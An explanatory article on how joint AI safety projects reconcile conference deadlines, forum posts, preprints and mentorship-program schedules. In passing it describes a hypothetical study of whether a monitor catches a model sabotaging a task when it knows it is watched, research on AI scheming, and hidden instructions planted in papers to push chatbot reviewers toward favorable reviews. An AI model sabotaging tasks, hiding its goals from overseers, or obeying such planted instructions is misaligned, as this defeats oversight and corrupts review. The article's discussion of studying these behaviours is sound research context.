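# Publishing AI safety research jointly: how academics and safety organizations reconcile different outputs and deadlines

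## Who takes part in joint AI safety projects, and what does each need from them?

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Universities, nonprofits and the companies that build the largest AI models all do this research, often together. A joint project's authors include academics and people from a safety nonprofit, an AI company or a mentorship program. Mentorship programs pair newer researchers with experienced ones for a fixed number of weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) has authors from four institutions: MIT, the governance research center GovAI, the Brussels organization Pour Demain, and ERA Cambridge, which runs a research fellowship.

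Each partner has something to offer the others. Universities let researchers choose their own questions but cannot pay for computing on the AI companies' scale, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The companies control access to the leading models. Nonprofits are often better resourced and faster than university groups, and mentorship programs supply people who want to enter the field.

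The partners don't share an idea of the finished product. Each needs the output that counts for them, whether that is a conference paper, a forum post, an internal report, or a trained researcher. The same results can therefore make a project a success for one author and a wasted summer for another.

### Conferences, preprints and workshops

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, publish mainly through annual conferences. The three largest general ones, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each have a fixed submission deadline once a year. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set May 6 as the deadline for full papers and September 24 as the date for decisions. The conference is in December, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, so researchers present their papers seven months after submitting them. The position paper *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*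 (2025) argues that this annual cycle struggles to keep up with AI research, which goes out of date faster and faster.

Under the ICLR 2027 author guidelines, authors must upload an abstract by September 11, 2026 and the paper, with at most nine pages of main text, by September 16. ICLR's front page lists both dates a week or so later. Reviews come out about six weeks after submission, and authors then have two weeks to respond publicly and revise the paper if they wish. Reviewers then confer in private with the area chairs who oversee them, and authors learn the decision on December 9.

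ICLR uses double-blind review, so reviewers and authors cannot see each other's identities. The conference rejects outright any submission that reveals who wrote it. After announcing decisions, it adds the authors' names to every submission, including the rejected ones.

Papers in the main conference track are archival, which means they count as formally published and their authors may not submit the same work to another archival venue. Dual submission, or sending one paper to two such venues at once, is also forbidden. If ICLR rejects a paper, its authors may submit it elsewhere, but the reviews and the submitted version stay online.

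The ban does not cover preprints or papers presented at non-archival workshops. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review, usually on arXiv. A non-archival workshop is a smaller meeting, attached to a conference, that reviews and presents papers without formally publishing them. Workshops also have later deadlines. The AI-Native Academia workshop at NeurIPS 2026 took submissions until August 29, almost four months after the main track closed.

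Some journals also suit the field well. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepts papers on a rolling schedule, and NeurIPS (2026) is giving 88 journal papers a place at this year's conference. But a rolling schedule doesn't guarantee a quick decision. Tokyo Tech's *A Conference, A Journal, AI, and I* (2026), written by a doctoral student, puts the usual wait for journal review at 3 to 18 months.

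### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

A forum post is a research write-up on a public discussion site, and researchers can publish it the day they finish it. The main sites are LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems act according to human values.

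Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, explains in the *LessWrong FAQ* how posts reach readers. Users vote posts up or down, and votes count for more when they come from users with high karma, a score earned through votes on their own writing. The home page ranks posts by score and age. By default it shows only posts that moderators have given "frontpage" status because they are of broad and lasting interest and try to explain rather than persuade. Each week the moderators also pick about three posts to email to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically more than half of them open the email. Readers criticize posts in the comments. A yearly LessWrong Review also selects the posts that have held up best over time, according to a notice beneath a post on METR's auditing role.

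The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 under the same team. Its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Non-members can submit a post and may wait a few days for a decision. Working on alignment professionally does not by itself qualify someone to join. The founders chose a forum over journals and conferences because it offered immediate publication and let many readers rate quality, which they likened to peer review.

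Voting on posts only loosely resembles peer review. Ruby asks users to upvote posts they want to see more of, so a high score reflects interest at least as much as correctness. A conference also assigns reviewers to any paper that passes its first checks, whereas nobody has to read a post, and one by an unknown author may get no comments.

### What each participant needs

A doctoral student may need to publish to graduate. The Tokyo Tech student needed two publications to graduate in September 2026. A journal had accepted one, and the student was waiting for a decision on a conference submission that could be the second. *"Publish or perish" will not perish* reports that most Chinese universities require a set number of publications for a doctorate and that most American ones do not. An American student without a quota still needs papers to get a faculty job, and a junior professor needs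 them for tenure. The pressure seems to be growing. Academica's *Research pressures rising as time, funding decline* describes a 2025 Elsevier survey of more than 3,000 researchers, 68% of whom felt more pressure to publish than two years earlier, though the survey covered every discipline and doesn't show how machine learning compares. Anonymous reviewers judge an academic's paper first, followed by thesis, hiring and tenure committees. The conference deadline matters because a graduation date or a tenure decision can depend on it.

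A fellow in a mentorship program has a few months to show an employer something. The programs differ in what that something is:

- LASR Labs, in London, puts fellows in teams of three or four and has each team write and submit a paper within 13 weeks. It presents the paper as evidence that they can do research.
- SPAR, which is part-time and remote, ends in a Demo Day where fellows present to safety organizations. Most of its projects lead to papers or preprints.
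- MATS, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, traditionally asks for a research plan midway and a talk at a closing symposium. In one large group of mentors, from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, fellows often get funding to finish afterwards, usually with a first-author or co-first-author paper.

The programs aim to produce researchers, and papers are one way to do that. LASR Labs advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Anthropic, which runs a four-month fellowship, reports full-time offers to over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts. It also reports in its job posting that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers, though University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* gives that figure for only one earlier cohort. These numbers come from recruiting pages, and ambitious applicants might have found such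 jobs anyway, but the figures show how the programs want outsiders to judge them. Mentors have other reasons to take part, such as the extra help and the practice in managing research that SPAR offers.

Safety nonprofits mostly write for decision-makers. METR, which tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, describes its purpose as informing the public, and METR (2025) planned for each of its main lines of work to inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. Many of its products are very different from conference papers. Its recent output includes an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, a finding that Anthropic and its critics could use immediately. Other organizations contribute by bringing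 people together. FAR.AI's newsletter *The Deception Problem* lists both a workshop for companies, government institutes and academics and a blog post among the organization's work on deceptive AI.

Outside testers of unreleased AI models often have to work to the developer's launch date. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long such testers had. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that so little time can make evaluations less rigorous. The developer may also have a say in what testers publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post.

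Nonprofits also answer to donors. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, worth roughly $40 million, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to the two dangers that worried it most: near-human-level AI agents with goals of their own, and safety techniques that stop working once AI becomes more capable than its overseers. It offered grants for single projects lasting six months to two years, general support for research nonprofits, and start-up money for new university labs, so a new professor may have to satisfy the funder as well as peer reviewers. Some organizations in this group are no longer nonprofits. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and was setting up a team to build safety products.

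Researchers inside AI companies also work to launch dates. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a more capable model on August 6, 2026, it published *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) the same day. This is a system card, the document in which a company describes a model's testing and risks. A safety result that arrives a week late for the card has missed its main use inside the company, however good it is. Managers and colleagues judge the work first, and anything public may then have to pass a company review, which can change, delay or stop it. A joint project can also give a company a few months to see whether a fellow is worth hiring, though no document records this benefit.

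### What a reviewed paper is worth, and to whom

The ICLR 2027 chairs gave four reasons for reviewing papers when they explained new limits on submissions. These reasons matter more to some participants in a joint project than to others.

The chairs think the most important purpose of peer review is to help researchers find the valuable work in a literature too large for anyone to read. This matters most to authors without a reputation, because a fellow's first paper is assigned readers just as a professor's is. METR needs this help less, since its readers already know where to find its reports. Review should also improve the work, partly because authors tighten a paper before strangers see it and partly through the criticism itself. Everyone on a team benefits from that, although an active comment thread can provide some of the same criticism within days.

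Safety organizations arguably have more credibility to gain with non-experts from peer review than their publishing habits suggest. The chairs are thinking of people who cannot judge a finding's technical merit but must make policy or business decisions that depend on it, and these are METR's intended readers. A government official has little use for a karma score, and a company that reports good news about its own model has an obvious interest in being believed. In both cases, approval from anonymous outside reviewers adds some credibility.

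The remaining purpose of publishing is to help institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. Students and fellows benefit most from this. A company researcher with a secure post benefits much less, as does a nonprofit whose donors ask mainly about particular dangers.

The chairs also distinguish between correctness and significance, both of which reviewers judge. They consider correctness, or whether convincing evidence backs the main claims, mostly objective. They call significance, or whether a finding is new, unexpected and important, "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's shared taste. A safety nonprofit can rely on the reviewers' judgment of correctness and its own judgment of importance, but the student on the same paper has to satisfy the reviewers on both.

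### An illustrative project

In a hypothetical project, four people start work on June 1, 2026: a PhD student, a fellow in a summer mentorship program, a mentor from a safety nonprofit, and a researcher at the AI company whose model they test. They study whether a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning can still catch the model sabotaging a task when the model knows the monitor is there.

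| Participant | What would count as success | Who judges it | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student | A first-author paper in a main conference track | Anonymous reviewers, then a thesis committee | Graduation in May 2027 |
| Program fellow | A visible result with the fellow's name on it, leading to a job or more funding | Program staff and hiring managers | The end of August 2026 |
| Nonprofit mentor | Evidence that leads companies or governments to change how they monitor models | Safety researchers, officials and donors | While people still use the models tested |
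| Company co-author | A method the company can use, and permission to publish it | Colleagues, managers and company reviewers | The next model launch, on a date the others may not know |

The project starts 26 days after the NeurIPS deadline and about fifteen weeks before the ICLR deadline, and the fellow's program will end before the ICLR deadline. If the experiments go well, the mentor could post the results on the Alignment Forum in early September. The mentor could then reasonably consider the project finished, but the student could not.

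## Should safety organizations write conference papers at all?

Many safety researchers in the mentor's position would stop at the forum post, and some think a conference paper would add little except delay. Others think good safety results reach too few people because the researchers never turn them into papers.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued for writing papers in *Publish or perish* (2023), a short LessWrong post that started a long argument in the comments. He was writing about people outside both universities and AI companies, mainly those around LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much of AI safety. When he urged them to publish in machine learning venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers,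 and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Krueger replied that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were taking AI's risks more seriously as the technology improved. He said an organization that can't write papers can learn, or hire someone who can. To address the lack of motivation, he suggested that funding should depend on "legible outputs", work that outsiders can read and judge. He calls his account a stylized version of a few conversations, so it doesn't show how common each reason for not publishing was.

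Krueger also offered the cynical explanation that a group builds a moat around its research by not publishing it properly, because newcomers have to talk to the group and stronger competitors stay away. Several commenters rejected this. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many academic journals charge for access. Another thought boredom was a more likely motive, since formatting a paper and getting it through review is tedious. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of people's behavior and the incentives behind it, not accusing anyone of bad intentions.

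### Readers, citations and credit

Research published only as a forum post may not reach decision-makers in industry and government, whom METR and similar nonprofits want to reach. A former research consultant who used to summarize evidence for such decision-makers reported almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar or a publication archive did not list.

The consultant was commenting on a 2022 LessWrong post that urged authors to put their more substantial forum posts on arXiv, mainly because more people would find them there. An arXiv paper appears in scholarly searches and newsletters, and people who find it can see its citations, which brings more readers and then more citations. Other authors can also cite it with less embarrassment than a forum post.

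The post's author was less sure about a further benefit, priority, which is credit for having an idea first. Someone could perhaps extend an idea from a forum post and claim all of it, because academics don't count the post as a publication. A commenter under *Publish or perish* warned more firmly that people who publish only on LessWrong risk having their ideas stolen. Neither gave an example.

Academics who find a forum post may still dismiss it or struggle to understand it. One of Krueger's commenters had shown LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning. Some assumed that an author they had never heard of must be unknown for a reason. Others couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to tell whether it was wrong. Another commenter, who worked in mainstream machine learning research, had disliked academic writing as a student but often found LessWrong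 research even harder to understand, and had heard the same from colleagues.

One supporter of forum posts, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site to LessWrong, guessed that a careful post gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort. An academic replied that authors can write the paper and then link to it from the forum, and that one leading expert's attention is worth more than that of many casual readers. The first commenter answered that forum links to long PDFs lose about 80% of their readers. A third commenter proposed giving policymakers the same findings as a preprint and as a forum post, and comparing how much they believed each. That experiment would be more informative than the guesses about readership, because a safety nonprofit cares more about who believes a result than about how many people open it.

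The citation figures are anecdotal too. David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, helped turn a LessWrong post into an arXiv paper on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The paper received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by 2022. Two later papers that Manheim also adapted from forum work had no recorded citations yet, but they had been out for only about a year. The Goodhart paper shows that a forum idea can find academic readers, but nobody can say how much the paper added without knowing how often people would have cited the original post.

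### Feedback and practice

Manheim was also one of Krueger's main defenders in the comments, arguing mostly that writing for reviewers makes him think more clearly. He warned that researchers who write only for the forum can easily convince themselves they are making progress, when a reviewer would quickly show that the work repeats something they hadn't read or that they hadn't thought it through.

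He also worried that people who have never written a peer-reviewed paper can't weigh the downsides well, because they don't know the process, and never develop the skills needed to move to academic outlets later. He thought everyone should write at least one. This argument applies better to a fellow in a mentorship program than to an established mentor, who may have published many papers already and have little to learn from another.

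Manheim argued for a nudge from funders on the grounds that a publication is a public good, since most of the benefit goes to people other than its author. Authors who count only their own costs and benefits will therefore publish less than the field needs. An opponent answered that other incentives already encourage publishing, because grants, jobs and status reward visible signs of progress. Academics respond by overselling results, chasing fashionable topics and splitting one finding into several papers. Both problems are real, and tying grants to papers would reduce the shortage of publications but make these habits worse.

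### The case for stopping at a post

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. ICLR currently takes twelve weeks from deadline to decision, which matches his estimate, and NeurIPS took twenty this year. A team that finishes just after a deadline waits much longer. By the time reviewers accept a paper about a weakness in a particular model, the developer may have replaced the model.

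Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, described a related attitude. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) within two years might feel that there is no time to stand around writing. Hilton did not say that he agreed. The same expectation can also support the opposite conclusion. One of Krueger's commenters recalled that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and argued that time had now run out. On that view, these researchers should hurry to make their work readable to outsiders, though they would still have little reason to wait for a conference's approval.

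The most detailed case against papers came in a comment from a full-time alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed alignment work in two years. The researcher divided the job into figuring things out, explaining them to people already worried about AI, and explaining them to the wider machine learning community, and thought all three deserved some effort. But the researcher estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would at least halve the first two kinds of work, and would reduce them further if the hope of acceptance changed what people chose to study.

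That last possibility is the most serious objection to papers, because writing faster doesn't help an author who has picked a less important question. It is also hard to test. Nobody sees the projects that researchers drop because they expect reviewers to dislike them, and the factor of two is one person's estimate.

The same commenter thought a blog post free of insider jargon was about as likely as a conference paper to reach machine learning researchers, and took far less time to write. Few people read most conference papers closely. An author who wants something that looks serious and is easy to cite can put a paper on arXiv and skip the review. Instead of papers, the commenter wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them for comments before publishing anything about their work, and asked them questions about their papers. Some replied that they had never met anyone, besides their collaborators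 and referees, who had read the paper in detail.

Manheim accepted that this worked but called the researcher unusually proactive. He added that most people in the community don't approach strangers so readily, and that early-career researchers without a doctorate struggle to be taken seriously unless they have a record others can check. His reply seems right for the fellow and the student in a joint project, who may need a paper to show before they can get an expert's attention by email, as a known researcher can.

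A different worry concerns the research itself. In *leogao's Shortform*, a running collection of short posts, leogao advises researchers with good intuitions not to think about what will go into the paper, and instead to run experiments that satisfy their curiosity until they are convinced that something is true. A team could follow this advice and still write a paper afterwards, though a fellow with thirteen weeks has much less room to do so than a salaried researcher. The advice is also meant for people whose intuitions are already good, and most fellows are still developing theirs.

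### Writing a paper, posting it and having it reviewed

Much of this disagreement shrinks once a team separates three decisions: whether to write its result as a paper, with a survey of earlier work and enough detail for others to check the method; whether to post the paper as a preprint; and whether to submit it to a conference or journal. Each step has its own drawbacks, and a team can stop after any of them.

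| Decision | Extra work | What the team gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the result as a paper | Roughly 100 to 150 hours in two cases where authors started from a forum post | Clearer claims, a comparison with earlier work, practice for junior authors | Less time for research |
| Post a preprint | Under an hour for an experienced arXiv author, possibly weeks for a newcomer | A place in scholarly searches, easier citation, a dated claim to the idea | Nobody has to read it |
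| Submit it for peer review | Revisions and replies to reviewers, during a wait of about 12 to 20 weeks at ICLR or NeurIPS | Assigned readers and, if accepted, a publication that universities count | Uneven reviews and pressure to choose questions that reviewers like |

**Writing** takes the most labor. The figures in the table come from Manheim and a co-author, Issa Rice. Turning the Goodhart post into a paper took several people about 100 hours, including time spent extending the argument to points where Manheim disagreed with the original. Their other paper began as a post by Rice about why people work on the theoretical foundations of AI agents. Rice spent perhaps 20 hours writing the post, not counting the reading behind it, and logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. Manheim added 20 to 60 hours and was surprised by the total.

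For a fellow working 40 hours a week, 150 hours is more than a quarter of a 13-week program. Manheim thought that adding text, figures and citations improved the work, but that adopting a more scholarly style and struggling with page margins did not. Both papers were conceptual, so an experimental team might need more or less time. A team that plans a paper from the start would avoid some of the conversion work.

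AI has probably made it easier to turn finished research into a paper. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) describes giving a coding agent a few example papers and a general outline of the research process. After a few hours on a machine with graphics processors, the agent could produce a plausible workshop submission, including experiments. Such an agent can also turn a finished forum post into a properly formatted draft, so "we don't know how to write ML papers" is a weaker excuse than it was in 2023. Researchers still have to check the claims and find the earlier work that matters. And if anyone can generate a competent-looking paper in an afternoon, the format is no longer evidence of the author's competence, which was part of its appeal to unknown researchers.

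Posting a preprint is quick for people who have done it before. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said in 2022 that submitting one usually took less than 15 minutes. First-time authors faced more obstacles. They might need an endorsement from an established author, although an academic email address often removed the need. Volunteer moderators could also reject a paper without giving a reason.

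Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, tried to publish on arXiv a post about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorizing its training examples. ArXiv rejected his first version, which was a printout of the post to PDF. Other commenters blamed the formatting and thought the research was clearly good enough, but arXiv then rejected a properly typeset version too. Nanda concluded that posting to arXiv took more effort than its supporters described, though it might still be worth doing.

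Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, suggested a rule of thumb that work that took less than 300 hours probably doesn't belong on arXiv. Three full-time fellows together pass 300 hours in their third week. But spending enough hours doesn't guarantee a good paper, and Hendrycks warned that a person's first research project usually isn't good enough to post. An academic co-author helps a joint project here, because someone who has posted many papers knows the conventions and can handle the submission.

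Peer review takes a long time, but the authors spend much less of that time working on the paper, because they can start another project while they wait for the reviews. If they have already released a preprint, others can use the result at once, and Hobbhahn's three months delay only the conference's decision. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference. The anonymity rules limit how a team may publicize a paper during review, but they don't require the team to keep the findings secret.

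Both sides see value in preprints. Manheim said he unambiguously favored starting with arXiv papers, because they bring many of the benefits without the burden of review. His neuroscience-minded opponent thought arXiv a great choice in some cases. They still disagree about whether review adds enough to justify going on to a conference paper, and whether the prospect of review distorts the work that comes before it.

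### Has the field suffered from its distance from academia?

Transformer's article on insularity argues that AI safety avoided the slowness of academic institutions by building its own system for training, funding and publishing, but gave up outside scrutiny. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities and know one another socially. A few ideas can then dominate, and people may mistake agreement among friends for evidence.

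The Transformer article's most specific example concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by examining its internal workings. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle human language, complained that trainees in mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The article names none of these methods, so it is hard to judge how much effort the trainees wasted. One of Krueger's commenters similarly described forum discussions that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before, but admitted to being unable to follow the mathematics.

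If these complaints are accurate, an honest search for related work would prevent much of the duplication, and a team has to do that search for any kind of paper. Conference reviewers provide a second check, since one of them may know the older literature.

The article also describes a 2025 paper about research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. Its authors fear that this research could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language about fifty years ago. Most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping group of writers who already expect very powerful AI soon, and who may therefore read too much into what a model does. This concern deserves attention, but it is a weak argument for conference papers. The ape researchers were mostly academics who published in scientific journals, and they still saw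 what they hoped to see. Reviewers who share an author's assumptions will miss the same problems, so it helps to have outside reviewers, who are less likely to share them.

Readers who commented on the Transformer article thought it overstated the separation. One called most of the criticism a few years out of date. Before ChatGPT, training programs recruited mainly from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where most of the interested people were. Now they recruit elsewhere too. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, advertises on LinkedIn, for example. Another reader pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's efforts to involve academics, including a £15 million grant program whose organizers could fund only half the projects they wanted to.

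The second reader also wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the rest do work that academics find uninteresting. If so, the people entering the field now are much less isolated than those Krueger was complaining about. But when academics find a safety question uninteresting, a program that insists on conference papers will discourage its fellows from studying it, as Krueger's opponent feared. Someone who runs an AI safety program had a different criticism, agreeing with the article that the field prioritizes fast progress within accepted approaches over checking its assumptions.

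The article also suggests that AI safety loses some public trust by working outside scientific institutions. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. But the survey was about scientists in general, so it can't show whether a minister or a journalist would believe a METR report more readily if NeurIPS had accepted it.

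### How much is the review worth?

The value of the last step depends on whether reviewers catch mistakes, and machine learning reviewers have a poor reputation even among people who want more papers. The position paper *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) assumes that flawed work gets through. It argues that better procedures are unlikely to solve this, because reviewers have too little incentive to do the job well and institutions are comfortable with the current system. leogao goes further and warns that most papers are terrible and don't replicate, meaning that researchers who repeat the work don't get the same result.

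Reviewing is also unpaid and hard, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML expanded its ethics policy to condemn the practice, and it banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell a chatbot to write a favorable review. A safety nonprofit that submits a paper for expert criticism may therefore get feedback from a chatbot instead, which it could have gotten itself the same day.

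Poor review at conferences doesn't make forum comments reliable, and a post may get no comments. But an advantage of forum comments is that they appear in public beneath the claim. A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong considered this far better than the journal system, in which experts discuss papers privately, and thought other sciences should adopt public comments too. The position paper's proposed track would bring something similar to conferences by giving researchers a respected place to publish critiques of earlier papers, including their own.

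A planned journal would try to combine the two systems. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces a peer-reviewed journal for foundational alignment research, which its founders think current venues serve badly. They intend to review papers quickly, pay and credit reviewers, and have them summarize each paper they assess. Payment and credit would address the weak incentives that the position paper describes. The journal could suit a nonprofit that wants expert scrutiny and doesn't need a famous venue. It would help a doctoral student less at first, because hiring and thesis committees already know how to value a NeurIPS paper and would have to learn how to value one from a new journal.

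### The decision inside a joint project

Krueger and his critics mostly imagine a safety organization deciding by itself, with staff who would have to learn academic writing and give up research time to do it. In a joint project, the student needs the paper anyway, and the student's supervisor knows the conventions. The nonprofit mentor can contribute comments and a few corrections, and get a citable version of the result for much less than 150 hours of work.

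The mentor's larger risk comes at the start, when the team picks its question. The student has reason to prefer an experiment that reviewers will recognize as new, while the mentor may prefer a less original test on the models people use now. In the hypothetical project, a monitor's success rate against a sabotaging model is easy to measure and would suit both. If the mentor instead wanted a quick check of one company's safety claims, the student would probably be better off on another project, and the mentor could publish the check as a post.

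## How does a three-month project fit the conference calendar?

A team writing a conference paper has to meet a deadline it didn't set. Mentorship programs last about three months, and each of the three big conferences takes papers once a year. A project can easily end a few weeks after a deadline, when the next is months away, or a few weeks before one, so that the fellow's funding runs out before the paper is due.

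### Program lengths

The main phase of MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally at 40 hours a week. This year's summer program ran from June through August, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists a ten-week program from September 28 to December 4. The winter program will run from January 19 to April 10, 2027, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and MATS plans a summer program from June 1 to August 20.

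SPAR's spring 2026 program also lasted three months, from February 16 to May 16, but participants chose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week. That comes to 65 to 260 hours each, compared with 480 for a MATS fellow who works full-time for 12 weeks.

Fellows can't spend all of those hours on experiments. In the large MATS group with mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week and are assigned projects from week 2. Fellows also have to prepare a midway research plan and a poster for the closing symposium.

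Many fellows get a funded extension to continue their research. At MATS, the extension starts about two weeks after the main phase and lasts 6 to 12 months, so the main phase is at most a third of an extended project. MATS is offering winter 2027 fellows $7,680 a month during the extension, plus computing resources. About 75% of fellows continue, and MATS estimates that the extension accounts for roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

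### Deadlines, decisions and presentations

ICLR published two sets of dates for its 2027 conference. Its July author guidelines had papers due on September 16. In September, its call for papers instead gave September 18 for abstracts, September 25 for papers and December 16 for decisions. The later dates were still on ICLR's home page in November, after submissions had closed, so those are the ones that count. Teams can't count on getting extra days, though, because the July guidelines had called their deadlines final and ICML says it gives no extensions under any circumstances.

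ICML has listed dates for 2027, but it had not posted its call for papers by the end of November, so the dates could still change. The decision date for ICML 2026 comes from a third-party listing, AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* schedules the workshops for April 29 and 30, the last two days of a five-day event, which leaves April 26 to 28 for the main conference.

| Venue | Paper due | Decision | Presentation | Weeks from deadline to presentation |
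|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, main track | January 28, 2026 | April 30 | July 7–9, Seoul | 23 |
| ICML 2026, interpretability workshop | May 8, 2026 | June 12 | July 10 or 11, Seoul | 9 |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | May 6, 2026 | September 24 | December 8–11, Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | 31 |
| NeurIPS 2026, workshops | August 29, 2026 (suggested) | By September 29 | December 11–13, same cities | 15 |
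| ICLR 2027, main track | September 25, 2026 | December 16 | April 26–28, 2027, San Francisco | 30 |
| ICLR 2027, workshops | February 1, 2027 (suggested) | By February 26 | April 29–30, San Francisco | 12 |
| ICML 2027, main track | January 22, 2027 | May 3 | August 2–4, Rio de Janeiro | 27 |

Authors in ICML's main track presented their work 23 weeks after submitting it this year, compared with nine weeks for the conference's interpretability workshop. The workshop also allowed submissions already under review elsewhere, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). A team could therefore submit a paper to NeurIPS on May 6, submit it to the workshop two days later, and present it in Seoul in July, before NeurIPS released its first reviews on July 22.

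ICLR authors get a decision about 12 weeks after submitting, and the conference takes place about 18 weeks after that. The second delay matters less to a student who needs an acceptance for a thesis committee than to a mentor who hopes to discuss the result with other researchers at the conference while people still use the models tested.

### A project that starts on June 1

Suppose the four people in the hypothetical monitoring project start on June 1, 2026, and the fellow's program lasts 12 weeks, ending around August 21. The student, the nonprofit mentor and the company researcher still have an income after that, but the fellow may not.

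The workshop deadline of August 29 comes almost 13 weeks into the project. A workshop paper can be short, and *Instructions*, the submission page of one NeurIPS 2026 workshop, sets a limit of four pages before references and appendices. The team needs one solid result, such as how often the monitor catches sabotage by a single model when the model is and isn't told about the monitor. They also need to repeat the test often enough to rule out chance, and find out who has tried something similar.

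The August 29 deadline also falls after the fellow's program funding ends and before any extension would start in early September. For this summer's 12-week program, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. A fellow in a program like this would have to finish early or work the last week unpaid. LASR Labs' 13-week program would just reach the deadline if it started on the same day.

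Workshop organizers can move the August date slightly because NeurIPS only suggests it, but giving authors more time leaves reviewers less. Organizers must send decisions by September 29, and NeurIPS may cancel a workshop whose organizers miss that date and stop responding. If the workshop rejects the paper, the next workshops at the three big conferences are ICLR's, with a suggested deadline of February 1, about five months after the first submission.

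The ICLR deadline of September 25 falls almost 17 weeks after the project starts. A week before that, the team has to submit a genuine abstract and a complete list of authors, since ICLR doesn't allow authors to be added later. For a full paper, reviewers will probably expect the team to test several models, compare its monitor with existing ones and rule out simpler explanations. The team would have only four weeks to turn a workshop paper into a full one, so it would have to collect most of the evidence during the summer.

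By then a fellow with an extension has been back at work for about three weeks. A fellow without one has gone five weeks without a stipend or computing budget. A four-month fellowship like Anthropic's would have lasted until the end of September and covered the deadline. But reviews arrive on November 5, and authors have until November 18 to answer them. If a reviewer asks for another experiment, someone has to be free to run it.

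The team should plan for a rejection. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Those submissions include papers that were withdrawn or that the chairs rejected for breaking the rules. Among the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, the acceptance rate was 39%.

After a rejection on December 16, the team has 37 days, including the holidays, to revise the paper for ICML. The next decision comes almost 20 weeks after the first, on May 3, 2027, and the presentation moves from late April to early August. A student graduating in May might get the acceptance just in time, depending on when the thesis committee meets. If ICML also rejects the paper and NeurIPS keeps a schedule similar to 2026's, the student will have left before NeurIPS decides. In 2026, authors had six days between ICML's decisions and the NeurIPS deadline, and NeurIPS announced its decisions on September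 24.

The team could also skip ICLR and aim for ICML from the start. The January 22 deadline is almost 34 weeks after June 1, which leaves time to repeat the tests on models released in the autumn. But the student would then have only one attempt before graduation. A fellow with a six-month extension would have funding until about early March, after the deadline but before the decision. The funding might also end before the reviews come out, which happened on March 24 this year. Without an extension, the fellow would have left five months before the deadline and might have another job. The team may not have to travel, since ICML made attendance optional for accepted papers in 2026, but the rules for ICML 2027 aren't out yet.

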